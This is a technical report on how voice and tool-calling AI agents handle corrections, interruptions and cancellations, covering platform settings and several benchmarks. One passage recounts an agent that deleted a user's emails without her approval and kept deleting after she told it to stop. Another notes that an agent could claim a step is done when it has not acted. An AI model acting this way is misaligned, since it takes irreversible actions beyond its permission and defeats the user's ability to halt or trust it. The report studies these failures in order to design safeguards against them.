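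Deepgram's guide gives the example of an agent that can hang up. The user says "that's all I need", and the agent starts to end the call. The user then adds "actually, put me through to a person". The agent cancels the function, but the call has already ended. Cancellation, which the guide calls "bookkeeping", does not undo what the function has already done.

The setting has two limits. It releases the call at the endpoint, which a timeout can also trigger, so a long pause mid-sentence could still lead to a purchase. A function without the setting runs at once, even if the model issued a deferred call before it. If a developer defers the booking but forgets to defer the confirmation email, the email could go out for a booking that never happens.

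ElevenLabs, which also hosts voice agents, gives developers three interruption settings for each tool, described in *Tool interruptions*. By default, the user can interrupt at any time. The developer can instead block interruptions only while the tool runs, or both while it runs and during the reply that follows. If several tools run together, the strictest setting applies to all of them, so a harmless lookup can become uninterruptible when it runs alongside a payment.

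Blocking interruptions while a tool runs prevents a half-finished order but can let a wrong one go through. If the tool has started with New York, the user can't stop it by saying "no, Boston." ElevenLabs also suggests blocking interruptions during a confirmation read-back. That works if the read-back reports something already done, but one that asks for permission should be easy to interrupt so the user can object.

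LiveKit's *Async tools* covers tools that run in the background while the conversation continues. By default, they run to completion no matter what the user does, because orders and payments often aren't safe to stop halfway, but a developer can mark them as cancellable. The model can list the running cancellable calls and cancel one by its number. A tool can switch off interruptions partway through, after which an attempt to cancel returns an error. This lets a developer build a commit point into a booking tool, which stays cancellable while it searches and fills in the form, then switches off interruptions just before it pays.

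| Platform | What happens by default when the user cuts in | Protection for irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Deepgram | Cancels the turn's calls and notifies the client | Hold the call until the turn ends |
| LiveKit, ordinary tools | Discards the result while the code runs on | Block interruptions |
| LiveKit, background tools | Lets the tool finish | Allow cancellation only up to a chosen step |
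| Pipecat | Cancels the call | Run the tool in the background |
| ElevenLabs | Lets the user interrupt | Block interruptions for the tool or the whole turn |
| OpenAI | Cancels the spoken response | Left to the developer's code |

### When the model sends the corrected call as well

When a user corrects a booking by saying "no, Boston", a model may start a second booking without cancelling the first. LiveKit offers four ways to handle a call to a tool that is already running, but it compares only the tools' names, so it treats a correction the same way as a request for a second booking.

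| Setting | "New York, no, Boston" | "New York for me, Boston for my daughter" |
|---|---|---|
| Allow (default) | Books both | Books both |
| Reject | Refuses Boston and directs the model to cancel New York | Refuses Boston |
| Replace | Cancels New York and books Boston | Cancels New York by mistake |
| Confirm | Returns the New York details and requires the model to confirm Boston | Does the same |

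With the default, the user who wanted one ticket gets two. "Replace" handles that user's correction well if the running tool can be cancelled, but the family that wanted two tickets gets only one. "Confirm" is the safest choice for bookings because the model can use the conversation to tell the two cases apart, though the model still has to cancel the New York call itself.

Google Cloud's guide warns that its model occasionally repeats a function call before the first result has arrived, and suggests that the developer's software can ignore the duplicate. But software that compares only function names would also ignore the corrected booking to Boston. It should compare the arguments too, and treat a call with a different destination as a possible correction.

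### When the cancellation arrives too late

A cancellation message can reach the developer's software after the work is done. Deepgram's *Function Call Cancelled* says the software should stop work on the listed calls, send no results for them, and roll back anything it has already committed. If the function runs on the developer's own server and the request has reached it, Deepgram discards the response, but the function has still run.

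A discarded response may contain the booking reference the agent will need to undo the booking, so the developer's software should keep its own copy of the reference.

Google's interface for live conversation has a similar message. According to the reference page *LiveServerToolCallCancellation class* on pub.dev, the message identifies calls that should not have run, and the connected software may try to undo their effects. The message appears only when the user interrupts the model's turn. If the user says "no, Boston" after the model has finished saying "I'm booking your ticket now", there is no turn to interrupt, so the software probably can't rely on receiving a cancellation. The model would have to recognise the correction and act on it.

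None of these messages proves that a cancellation worked. RASSG counts a cancellation as timely only if the acknowledgement arrives before the deadline. A live agent should likewise wait for an acknowledgement before telling the user that a booking is cancelled. Until the airline answers, the agent can say "I'm trying to cancel it", but "I've cancelled it" would be a guess. If the airline replies that the booking went through, the agent has to undo a completed action, which is a different problem.

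### When "no" or "wait" is meant for someone else

A user who is booking a flight might turn to a child and say "No, put that down," or tell a colleague "Wait, I'm on the phone." If the agent takes either remark as a correction, it cancels a booking the user still wants.

Some false cancellations happen when the user hasn't said anything. In Pipecat, a cough or background noise can count as an interruption, which stops the agent's speech and by default cancels any running call. If no words follow, Pipecat runs the model once so that it can either ask the user to repeat themselves or continue from where it stopped. *Voice Agents* mentions that false cancellations can also happen when the microphone picks up the agent's own voice from the loudspeaker.

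Pipecat offers several filters for interruptions, but they can also block real corrections. A developer can require a minimum number of words before speech counts as an interruption, so that "okay" and "yeah" don't stop the agent. A minimum of three words would also filter out "wait", "stop" and "no, Boston". Muting the user while the agent speaks discards everything the user says, including corrections. With interruptions turned off instead, Pipecat still transcribes the speech and answers it afterwards, but by then the booking may have gone through.

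Pipecat also supports a model that separates real interruptions from acknowledgements such as "uh-huh". That model wouldn't help when the user tells the child "No, put that down", because the remark is a real interruption but has nothing to do with the booking. The agent needs to identify whom the user was addressing. RASSG's network doesn't receive that information directly, so a "no" to someone else could raise *p* as much as one meant for the agent.

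The cancellation rule can take this doubt into account. Suppose that 80% of the "waits" meant for the agent lead to a changed value, and ignore other reasons for a change. If *a* is the chance that the user was talking to the agent, *p* is 0.8 × *a*. With four seconds of progress and the earlier costs, the agent should cancel under these conditions:

| Situation | Threshold for *p* | Required *a* |
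|---|---|---|
| Stale execution costs 10, cancelling costs 1 | 0.25 | 31% |
| Stale execution costs 2, cancelling costs 1 | 0.75 | 94% |
| Stale execution costs 10, cancelling costs 5 | 0.58 | 73% |

The 80% is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. When a mistake would be serious and the agent can easily start again, it should stop even if the "wait" was probably meant for someone else. The last row of the table could describe booking the final seat on a flight, which another customer may buy while the agent sorts out the misunderstanding.

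An agent can therefore accept weaker evidence for stopping than for acting. The Echo in Portland sent a recording because it interpreted background talk as permission. If it had stopped instead when it heard that talk, the couple would have lost nothing.

An agent that hears an unclear "no" often doesn't have to choose straight away. It can stop talking, hold any actions it hasn't started and let searches finish. If the deadline for a running call leaves enough time, it can ask "Should I go on with the booking?" Otherwise, it has to apply the rule and then tell the user what it did. Pipecat's guide warns that a model that cancels too readily may silently discard a result the user was waiting for. If the agent says "I've stopped the booking", the user can restart it in a few words instead of possibly finding out at the airport that it was cancelled.

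## Handling corrections after the action has begun

Users often discover that an agent has misunderstood them only when it replies. Suppose someone asks for "a desk lamp for me and Sam" and the agent answers, "I've ordered two lamps." The user wanted one lamp to share, but the shop already has the order, so the agent can no longer withhold it. The agent has to work out what the user meant, undo what it can and explain what it can't undo.

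### Corrections that follow the reply

Conversation analysts call this third-position repair. One person says something, the other responds in a way that reveals a misunderstanding, and the first person corrects it (Schegloff, 1992, *Repair after Next Turn*). In one of Schegloff's recordings, a press officer at a civil defence headquarters asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. He starts pointing out shelters. She tells him she means the roads, and he says "Oh!" and answers again about the roads.

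*Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) stresses that such a repair can come before the misunderstanding affects what people do next. That was true for the engineer, who had only pointed. An agent that can buy things may make the purchase as part of its response, so the harm can come before the correction.

Schegloff found that these corrections have up to four parts, nearly always in the same order. Speakers can leave out any of them.

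| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| An opening that signals a repair | "No," |
| Acceptance of an apology or excuse | "that's okay," |
| Rejection of the misunderstanding | "I don't mean one each," |
| The repair itself | "I mean one to share." |

When a correction that opens with "no" follows a yes-or-no question, the "no" can be mistaken for the answer. In one recording, a host teases her guests for dressing up, and one of them asks whether she recognises his uniform. She replies, "Yes. No, I meant Frieda", because a "no" at the start would have sounded like her answer. A user might do the same when an agent says, "I've ordered two lamps. Shall I add bulbs?" By replying "Yes. No, I meant one lamp", the user accepts the bulbs and then corrects the lamp order. An agent that treats the "no" as a change of answer would drop the bulbs.

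Like self-repairs, these corrections don't always contain "no". *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication* reports that Italian callers to an automatic railway information service often corrected it by repeating themselves more loudly. A shopping agent could mistake a repeated request for a second order unless it considers what the user is responding to.

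The correction can also come much later. On a radio call-in show, a teenager said that suburban children don't usually rob for the sake of the object. After a long stretch of other talk, the host mentioned a child robbing a store, and the teenager explained that he had meant school vandalism. Likewise, a user may not notice the second lamp until the agent mentions the delivery. This is another reason for the agent to keep an accurate record of its actions.

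Sometimes the listener realises the mistake first. In another recording, a visitor asks a receptionist whether she has a calendar, and she reaches for the one on her desk. When he asks for one that hangs on the wall, she says, "Oh, you want one." Schegloff had only a handful of such cases, but an agent could use the same kind of clue. If the user asks, "Will it reach both our desks?", the agent should suspect that they wanted a single lamp and raise the problem before the user does.

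All of this depends on the reply showing what the agent understood. A user who hears "I've ordered two lamps" can spot the mistake, but one who hears only "Done" won't find it until the parcel arrives. The agent should therefore repeat the important values when it reports the result, even after an explicit read-back.

### Tests of "No, that's not what I meant"

In *No that's not what I meant*, Balaraman, Eshghi and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3 models on these corrections in question-and-answer conversations. The models did poorly at first but improved significantly once the researchers exposed them to examples.

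*Repairs in a Block World* (Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi, 2024) tested models that also process images. People told a simulated robot which of ten similar blocks to move and where to put it. The robot pointed to the block it had chosen, and the person corrected the robot if the choice was wrong. The researchers then asked models, and 22 people in a separate study, to pick the right block based on the same conversations.

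| | First instruction | After a correction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 41% |
| LLaVA, without training on the task | 24% | 13% |
| Idefics2, without training on the task | 18% | 0% |
| Idefics2, trained only on corrections | 21% | 58% |
| Random choice | 10% | 10% |

The correction helped people and GPT-4o, but the two smaller models did worse after it until they had some training. A correction such as "the block to the right" makes sense only in relation to the block the robot pointed to, so a model has to interpret the user's words in light of its own mistake. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

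The robot only pointed before the correction, so it had nothing to undo. An agent that has already acted needs to know the state of the action before it can choose a tool call. *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025) gives the example of a user who says "Transfer 50 euros to Robert" and then "No 40". It proposes marking each tool call as either an update to an existing action or a new action. That works while the bank can still change the transfer. If Robert already has the 50 euros, a new transfer of 40 would leave him with 90, so the agent should instead try to get 10 back.

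### Stopping, checking and undoing

A practical procedure for an agent that has acted on the wrong instruction has five steps:

1. **Stop further effects.** Hold any remaining step that depends on the mistake, even if the correction is still unclear.
2. **Establish what has happened.** Check with the shop, bank or calendar, because the conversation may not show whether a call succeeded.
3. **Reverse or compensate.** Reversing an action restores the earlier state, as when the agent moves a meeting back. Compensation is a new action that offsets an effect the agent can't reverse, such as a refund or a second email correcting the first.
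4. **Correct the remaining steps.** Apply the new value wherever the old one would have gone, and keep the parts of the request that haven't changed.
5. **Tell the user the result.** Say what the agent has fixed, what is still pending and what it couldn't undo.

If an order times out, the agent may assume it failed and place it again, even though the shop received the first one. *Richard* (Chen, 2026) describes a prototype phone assistant that guards against this when it changes entries in a to-do service. It stores a receipt for each operation, and if the same request arrives twice, it returns the original receipt instead of repeating the change. Before writing, it also checks whether the entry has changed. The entry can still change between the check and the write, so the agent should read it again afterwards.

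### An order for two lamps

Suppose the lamps cost $40 each. The shop has charged $80 and emailed a confirmation to the user and Sam, and the agent is about to order two bulbs. The user says, "No, I meant one to share." The agent holds off on ordering the bulbs and looks up the lamp order.

| State of the order | Next step | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The shop can change the quantity | Reduce it to one | A $40 refund and the wrong email |
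| The shop can only cancel the whole order | Check the stock and current price, then offer to cancel and reorder | A possible price rise and the wrong email |
| The shop has sent both lamps | Offer to return one | Postage, a delayed refund and the wrong email |
| The shop's system doesn't respond | Check again before ordering anything | An order of unknown status |

Cancelling everything and starting again can be the worst choice. If the lamps were on sale and now cost $55, a new order would cost the user $15 more. Keeping one lamp and returning the other might cost only $6 in postage. Since both options cost money, the agent should let the user choose.

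The order of the steps also matters. If the agent orders a single lamp first and the cancellation then fails, the user has three lamps. If it cancels first and the lamp sells out, the user has none. Reducing the quantity on the existing order avoids both risks, so the agent should try that first.

The agent can't take back the email, but it can send Sam another one saying that the order is for one lamp, not two. If Sam has already paid the user half of $80, though, the user owes him $20. The agent doesn't know whether he has paid, so it should tell the user about the first email rather than assume that the second one fixed the problem.

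Once the shop has confirmed the change, the agent could say: "I ordered two lamps instead of one. The shop has cancelled the second, and the $40 refund should take five days. Sam's email still says two. Shall I send him a correction?" Saying only "All fixed" would leave out the pending refund and the email. The agent can then order one bulb.

### When the correction interrupts the reply

The user may correct the order while the agent is still talking. *EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four full-duplex voice models could change course in the middle of an answer. A synthetic user interrupted at a fixed delay after the model began speaking, and human reviewers then checked the rest of the model's answer against criteria written for that conversation.

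They identified three main ways the models failed. The table shows each one's share of the 527 failures across the four models. The remaining 2% had other causes.

| Failure | Example from the test | What it could mean for the lamp order | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual inertia: the model doesn't apply the change properly | The user rules out caffeine, and the model still recommends a caffeinated drink | "Got it, one lamp", but the order stays at two | 35% |
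| Interruption amnesia: the model forgets an earlier requirement | The model stops giving times in two time zones | The quantity is right, but the lamp goes to the wrong address | 38% |
| Objective displacement: the model drops the original task | The model answers an added question but abandons a comparison of regulations | The agent fixes the lamp and never orders the bulb | 25% |

No model passed more than half of the 200 conversations. Grok Voice Agent passed 48.5%, GPT-realtime 45.0%, Amazon Nova Sonic 2 26.5% and Gemini Live 2.5 Flash 16.5%. Grok met 85.5% of the individual criteria, but a model had to meet every criterion to pass a conversation. For orders, the pass rate is more useful than the share of criteria met, because an order sent to the wrong address fails even if the quantity is correct.

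The models also failed in different ways. Half of Nova's failures were contextual inertia, while Gemini more often dropped an earlier requirement or abandoned the task. A developer using Nova might therefore compare the order with the correction before confirming the order. With Gemini, listing the unfinished steps again after each interruption might help more.

To measure the effect of the interruption itself, Modi and colleagues took 48 of the conversations and waited until the models had finished speaking to give them the same information. Failures fell 40%, from 92 to 55. The comparison probably overstates the effect of interruptions, because a conversation entered the benchmark only after an automatic check had flagged a failure in an interrupted answer, and some of those failures might not have happened again even with the same interruption. This selection also means the pass rates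 don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use.

The simulated users never asked for bookings, purchases or messages, so every failure was a wrong answer rather than a wrong action. The results still show that a model can acknowledge a correction and then ignore it.

### Returning to the right step

A correction can also make an agent fail to resume its task. In an example from *IHBench* (Tang, Salimi and colleagues, 2026), an agent is reading back an email address when the caller says that it has no hyphen. A good reply accepts the new address and goes on to send the summary the caller was expecting, rather than stopping after the correction.

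IHBench contains 428 interruptions in 45 synthetic customer-service conversations, each with a procedure the agent has to follow. For every interruption, a language model judged whether the reply handled it properly and resumed at the right place. The table shows, for three kinds of interruption, the share of replies that met all the criteria.

| Model | Correction | Change of topic | "Mm-hm" or similar |
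|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Realtime 2, medium reasoning | 73% | 76% | 19% |
| GPT Audio | 76% | 77% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 63% | 78% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 57% | 82% | 13% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 55% | 80% | 46% |

Only 25 of the interruptions were corrections, too few to rank the models by that column. Even the best-scoring models got about one correction in four wrong. Scores in the last column are surprisingly low because many models restarted their sentence or moved to another step when they should have carried on. That could be a nuisance when an agent is explaining what it couldn't undo, since an "mm-hm" after it mentions the refund might stop it from getting to the email.

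The models that were best at advancing the procedure weren't always best at recovering from the interruption. GPT Realtime 2 led on the first measure, where the judge compared its replies with those of an older model, but was average on the second. Nearly all the models also got worse at advancing the procedure as the conversation went on, and those with openly released weights declined more steeply. A correction near the end of a long booking may therefore need more checking than one at the start.

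Tang and colleagues evaluated only the text of the next reply. A reply such as "I'm sending the summary now" could pass even if the model sent nothing, so a developer still has to test whether the agent carries out the step.

### Revising a task that runs in the background

Some tasks continue long after the conversation ends. If a user who has asked for an expense report says "stop", they could want to end the call, turn off the spoken updates or stop work on the report. Richard, a prototype assistant, has a separate control for each.

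| Control | What changes | What happens to the task |
|---|---|---|
| End the call | The voice connection closes | It continues |
| Mute | Notifications change | It continues |
| Revise | Richard records the new requirement | The current attempt continues with the old requirements, then the task waits for confirmation |
| Cancel | Richard asks the running work to stop | It ends, but changes already made elsewhere remain |

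Richard asks again before applying a revision so that users can tell whether it has only recorded a change or also used it. Each attempt keeps the version of the request it started with. In a controlled test, a new requirement created version 2 while the first attempt was running with version 1. When that attempt ended, the task waited until the user's confirmation created version 3, which the second attempt used. Chen acknowledges that changing the plan mid-attempt might be faster, but the assistant would then have to explain which operations had used the old requirements.

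Waiting for the attempt to finish makes sense for an expense report, because the worst result is an outdated draft. But the attempt to order a lamp might end up buying two, so the agent should stop it before it pays, and then ask the user.

The evidence for Richard is limited. In a live test, a script requested a small expense-analysis program, added a requirement and then disconnected. The task kept running, but failed when the outside model service stopped responding. A second attempt also stalled, and the testers cancelled it after more than twelve minutes. Neither attempt produced a program. No study has tested whether users understand the four controls.

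### How often users correct coding agents

The best data on corrections during real work come from typed requests to coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions that software developers had agreed to share. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and, in another 45.7%, pushed back after it had finished. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

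The 45.7% covers three different reactions:

- **Corrections**, such as "you changed the wrong file" or "actually, let's do X instead"
- **Rejections**, such as "undo that"
- **Failure reports**, such as "this still doesn't work"

A failure report usually means that the agent understood the request but did the work badly, so far fewer than 45.7% of turns correct a misunderstanding or change the request. The corrections category also combines misunderstandings with changes of mind. Users seem to change their overall goal fairly rarely. Baumann and colleagues classified users as doing so in about 5% to 8% of sessions, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The most common type of user kept the same goal and gave precise corrections about how to reach it.

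Claude Code users often interrupted just as the agent was about to start work. The command that ends the planning stage made up 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. At that point the user has seen the plan, and the agent hasn't yet changed any code. Voice agents could give users a similar chance to make corrections by describing a multi-step plan before taking the first step.

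Other interruptions came after the agent had started the wrong job. One user asked the agent to update a project's README file, but it began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. In another session, an agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite several corrections, because it never checked its assumption about which setting mattered.

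These rates may not apply to voice agents. The developers were early users of a new tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes it. A language model labelled the pushback, and it agreed with human labels on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases. Programmers can also restore earlier versions of their code, so letting an agent try something and correcting it afterwards is less risky for them than for a caller who may be unable to undo the purchase of a wrong ticket.

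### An inbox deletion that continued after "stop"

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described how an OpenClaw agent had begun deleting emails from her inbox. She had asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. From her phone, she told it to stop, but it continued until she ran to its host computer and stopped it there.

Yue said her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software shortens an agent's history to fit the model's limits, and that the instruction to wait was lost in the process. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox. This would explain why the agent started deleting without permission, but not why it continued after she told it to stop, since those messages came later. The agent may not have received them in time, or it may have received them and carried on.

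The two failures need different safeguards. To prevent the first, a developer can store the approval rule outside the conversation, where compaction can't remove it, and have the email tool block any deletion without a recorded approval. For the second, a "stop" from the user's phone should go directly to the software that runs the tools, which can block the next deletion without waiting for the model to process the message. Moving emails to a recoverable folder before deleting them permanently would also let the agent restore them from that folder after it stopped.

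## Testing whether an agent acts on the final intent

Tests of voice agents can miss failures. An agent can do well on recordings without corrections, or get a perfect score for what it says, and still book the wrong ticket. Yue's email agent similarly worked for weeks on a small test inbox before it deleted messages from her real one.

### A hundred requests with simulated tools

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, from April 2026, comes closest to testing the New York and Boston request directly. Its 100 recordings come from 12 people, some of them non-native English speakers, who received a description of a situation and made the request in their own way. Each request needs one to three tool calls, for tasks such as booking a flight or changing the account that pays a bill. The simulated tools always return the same results.

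An agent passes only if it calls exactly the expected tools with every argument correct. The table shows pass rates for six agents. "Fresh start" is this report's term for what the benchmark calls a false start.

| Agent | All requests | Filler | Pause | Hesitation | Fresh start | Corrected detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60.0% | 62.1% | 55.6% | 70.0% | 66.7% | 58.8% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54.0% | 58.6% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 58.3% | 35.3% |
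| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49.0% | 62.1% | 44.4% | 60.0% | 41.7% | 47.1% |
| Cascaded system | 45.0% | 44.8% | 44.4% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 17.6% |
| Grok | 43.0% | 48.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 58.3% | 29.4% |
| Ultravox | 41.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 35.3% |

GPT-Realtime did almost as well on corrected details as on requests in general, while the cascaded system did 27 points worse. Corrections therefore seem to hurt some designs much more than others.

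However, the last column rests on very few recordings. The paper lists 21 scenarios with corrections, but every score in the column is a multiple of 1/17, so the scores appear to cover only 17. GPT-Realtime passed 10 of these and the cascaded system passed 3. One more success would raise a score by about six points, and 10 out of 17 is consistent with a true rate from about 36% to 78%. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is probably real, but the order in the middle could easily change with new recordings. The requests in each column also differ in other ways, such as how many tool calls they need, so the gaps between columns don't measure the effect of corrections alone.

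### Searching for Rome when the user wanted Milan

In one recording, the user asks about flights to Rome on June 1, then changes the city to Milan and the date to June 3.

| Agent | First tool call, relative to end of speech | Arguments | Judge's verdict on the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 2.55 s after | Correct | Correct |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 4.23 s after | Correct | Wrong |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 2.27 s before | Wrong (Rome) | Wrong |
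| Grok | 2.47 s before | Wrong | Correct |
| Ultravox | 0.18 s before | Correct | Wrong |
| Cascaded system | 1.79 s after | Wrong (Rome) | Wrong |

Gemini Live 3.1 searched for Rome 2.27 seconds before the user had finished correcting the request to Milan. Waiting longer would help Gemini Live but not the cascaded system, which waited until the user had finished and still searched for Rome because its transcriber had finalised the first version before the correction arrived.

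According to the paper's text, only GPT-Realtime applied both corrections, but in its table Gemini Live 2.5 and Ultravox also have full marks for their tool-call arguments. Those two failed on their spoken replies. Ultravox, for example, interrupted the user to promise an update to a passport number. Grok used the wrong arguments, but the judge accepted its reply. The table lists no time for that reply, so the mark may be a mistake. A test that scored only replies would have passed Grok and failed two agents that had searched for the right flights.

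Even if Gemini Live 3.1 had discarded the Rome flights and searched again, it would still have failed the benchmark session. Chen and colleagues explain that an extra call makes a session fail, even if the agent made the call before the correction. A discarded search therefore lowers the pass rate as much as a wrong purchase does.

GPT-Realtime called a tool before the user finished in 10.8% of requests, the lowest share, and Grok did so in 41.6%, the highest. Among the five agents that process speech directly, GPT-Realtime also scored best on corrections and Grok scored worst. That fits the Rome case, but five agents are too few to establish a pattern.

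Some features of the benchmark make it a poor guide to payments and bookings:

- The simulated tools return results instantly, so an agent never has a running call to cancel.
- The user's side is a recording followed by 30 seconds of background noise. An agent that reads the booking back and waits for a "yes" will never hear one.
- GPT-4o judges the arguments and has instructions to accept numbers within 5% of the right one. If a user changed a payment from $310 to $300, an agent that sent $310 could pass.

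Gemini Live 3.1 gave no spoken response to 22 of the recordings but still made tool calls in 86% of those cases, which would worry anyone whose agent can spend money.

### Acting at all and acting correctly

A low pass rate can mean that an agent uses the wrong values or that it seldom acts. Chen and colleagues separate the two in their tests of Duopra on the same recordings:

pass rate = share of sessions with a tool call × share of those sessions that pass

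They ran each recording three times, for 300 sessions per system. They mainly compare Duopra with Realtime-Venus-Audio, the model they built it from. In the first three rows, the voice model hands each request to a second model, which calls the tools.

| System | Sessions with a call | Passed, of those | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realtime-Venus-Audio, with Qwen3-8B | 10.3% | 45.2% | 4.7% |
| Duopra, with Qwen3-8B | 86.7% | 51.5% | 44.7% |
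| Duopra, with DeepSeek | 77.0% | 64.1% | 49.3% |
| Duopra, calling tools itself | 81.3% | 58.6% | 47.7% |

Duopra passed 44.7% of sessions, up from 4.7% for the older system, because it acted more often. In the 31 sessions where the older system made a call, it passed 14 and Duopra passed 12. In the other 269, where the older system made no call, Duopra passed 122.

When Duopra did act, its main problem was wrong values. With Qwen3-8B, it made the right calls but got an argument wrong in 85 of the 300 sessions. Chen and colleagues don't break the results down by disfluency, so it is unclear how many of the wrong arguments were values the user had withdrawn. Duopra can handle some corrections. When one user asked for a laptop, switched to a tablet, asked for two and then settled for one, Duopra put a single tablet in the cart.

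The training rewards help explain why Duopra acts so readily. In one stage, the model lost 0.6 points each time it used a value the user had already corrected, but a full point for staying silent when it had all the information it needed. That balance makes sense for a model that hardly ever acted, but an agent that buys tickets should lose far more for using an old value than for waiting. Corrections and cancellations also made up only 3.6% of the tasks in that stage, so simply training on more of them may help.

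### Why newer scores are hard to compare

Other developers have tested newer systems on the same recordings, and Chen and colleagues collect the published results in a table. The developers used different set-ups and judges, so the table can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | Reported score | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime 1.5 | 60.0% | Original set-up, with GPT-4o as judge |
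| MOSS-Live | 51.0% | The developer's own figure for successful tool calls, not the pass rate |
| Duopra, with DeepSeek | 49.3% | Qwen3.8-27B as judge, three runs per recording |
| DuplexAgent-RSI | 47.0% or 49.0%, depending on the voice model | Arguments must match exactly |
| Gander, with GPT-5.6 | 40.0% | Original scoring scripts, with GPT-4o as judge |
| NemotronLabs VoiceChat | 33.0% | Judge not stated |

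Small differences in judging can change a score. A GPT-4o judge accepts "Vegas" for "Las Vegas", for example, while an exact comparison rejects it. The set-up can matter much more. Realtime-Venus-Audio's developers reported 42.0% when the model processed the recordings offline with the tool descriptions in its prompt. The model scored 4.7% in Chen and colleagues' live set-up, where it had to hand over each request.

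The best system in the Heartbeat Thinking tests scored 75% on the same recordings, but with yet another set-up. None of these newer figures measures corrections alone, so they don't show whether agents have become better at handling corrections since April.

### Edits that build up over a conversation

In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, all the corrections come within one request. Audio MultiChallenge, by Gosai and colleagues, also includes changes to what the user said several turns earlier. One of its four categories, Voice Editing, covers both kinds of change. The test contains 452 conversations of three to eight turns, recorded by 47 people. Each model receives the same conversation and answers only the last turn. A second model then checks the answer against a list of requirements, and the answer passes only if it meets all of them.

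The paper's dataset table seems to have swapped the conversation counts for two categories. It lists 83 conversations for Voice Editing and 117 for Self Coherence, which tests whether a model contradicts itself. But the Voice Editing scores are multiples of 1/117, and the Self Coherence scores are multiples of 1/83. Scale AI's public leaderboard, *AudioMultiChallenge*, also lists 117 conversations for Voice Editing. The score columns therefore appear to be right, but anyone quoting the category scores should check the labels first.

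| Model | Output | Voice Editing | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with reasoning | Text | 49.6% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Text | 43.6% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | Text | 26.5% | 26.1% |
| Voxtral Small 24B | Text | 33.3% | 26.3% |
| GPT Realtime | Text | 22.2% | 23.5% |
| GPT Realtime | Speech | 17.1% | 20.4% |

Voice Editing had the lowest average of the four categories, at 18.0%. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 17 points, but a live agent has to do it while the user waits.

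These scores understate how well the models handle ordinary conversations, because the people who recorded the test conversations continued each one until GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro made a mistake. Most failures came when a user made several changes and then asked for a summary or revision that included them all. Some of the stronger models did about as well on details the user had changed as on those the user hadn't. Their remaining difficulty may be keeping track of many requirements at once, which would also affect a long booking with no corrections.

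The leaderboard gives only overall scores. In April 2026, the best models that answered in speech were Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with reasoning, at 36.1%, and GPT-Realtime-1.5, at 34.7%. The margin of error was about 4.4 points for each, so Scale AI ranked them equally.

A month later, OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2 and reported that it scored "13.8% higher" than GPT-Realtime-1.5 on this test. GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 34.7%, so the new score would be about 48.5% if OpenAI means percentage points, or 39.5% if it means a relative gain. The result is for the highest reasoning setting, while the default is low. OpenAI gives no Voice Editing score, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from handling corrections better.

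Gosai and colleagues also replaced the human recordings with synthetic speech. Voice Editing scores rose from 30.2% to 33.7% for models that answered in text, but fell from 14.9% to 12.9% for those that answered in speech. Synthetic speech can therefore make corrections look easier or harder than they are, and much of the other evidence uses it.

### When corrected commands look easier than plain ones

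*Audio2Tool* (Pahwa, Beedu and colleagues, 2026) has far more corrections than the other tests. It contains about 30,000 synthetic commands for cars, homes and wearable devices, and 4,560 of them include a correction, such as "Set an alarm for 7... wait, make it 8." RASSG's developers also drew on this collection.

The table compares corrected commands with plain ones that contain a value, such as "Set the temperature to 72." An exact match means that the tool and every argument are correct.

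| System | Corrected: right tool | Corrected: exact match | Plain: right tool | Plain: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-Omni-30B | 81.5% | 24.8% | 84.6% | 15.6% |
| Whisper and Gemma 27B | 77.1% | 44.1% | 78.9% | 10.2% |
| Whisper and Qwen 8B | 61.8% | 34.5% | 67.4% | 10.8% |
| Correct transcript and Qwen 8B | 75.2% | 46.8% | 77.1% | 10.1% |

Choosing the right tool is much easier than filling in its arguments. If a user asks for an alarm at 7 and then corrects the time, an agent that chooses the alarm tool but sets the alarm for 7 has still failed.

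Every system had a higher exact-match score on corrected commands than on plain ones. This is more likely because the plain commands need more arguments, or ones that are harder to match exactly, than because corrections help. The two groups contain different commands, so the comparison can't show how a correction affects a system's score.

The last two rows do isolate the effect of transcription errors. With a correct transcript instead of Whisper's, Qwen 8B's exact-match score rose by 12.3 points on corrected commands and by 10.8 points on long recordings full of irrelevant talk. Transcription errors therefore don't seem to be much worse for corrections than for other difficult speech.

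### Checking the records instead of the reply

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania et al., 2026) tests agents on 278 customer-service tasks, such as exchanging a product or changing a flight. In each call, a simulated customer with a synthetic voice asks the agent for help with one task. Software then compares the shop's or airline's database with the correct final state, and a language model checks whether the agent told the customer what it should have.

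GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. The three voice agents, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, completed 31–51% when callers had American accents and no background noise. Their completion rates fell to 26–38% with varied accents, noise and interruptions.

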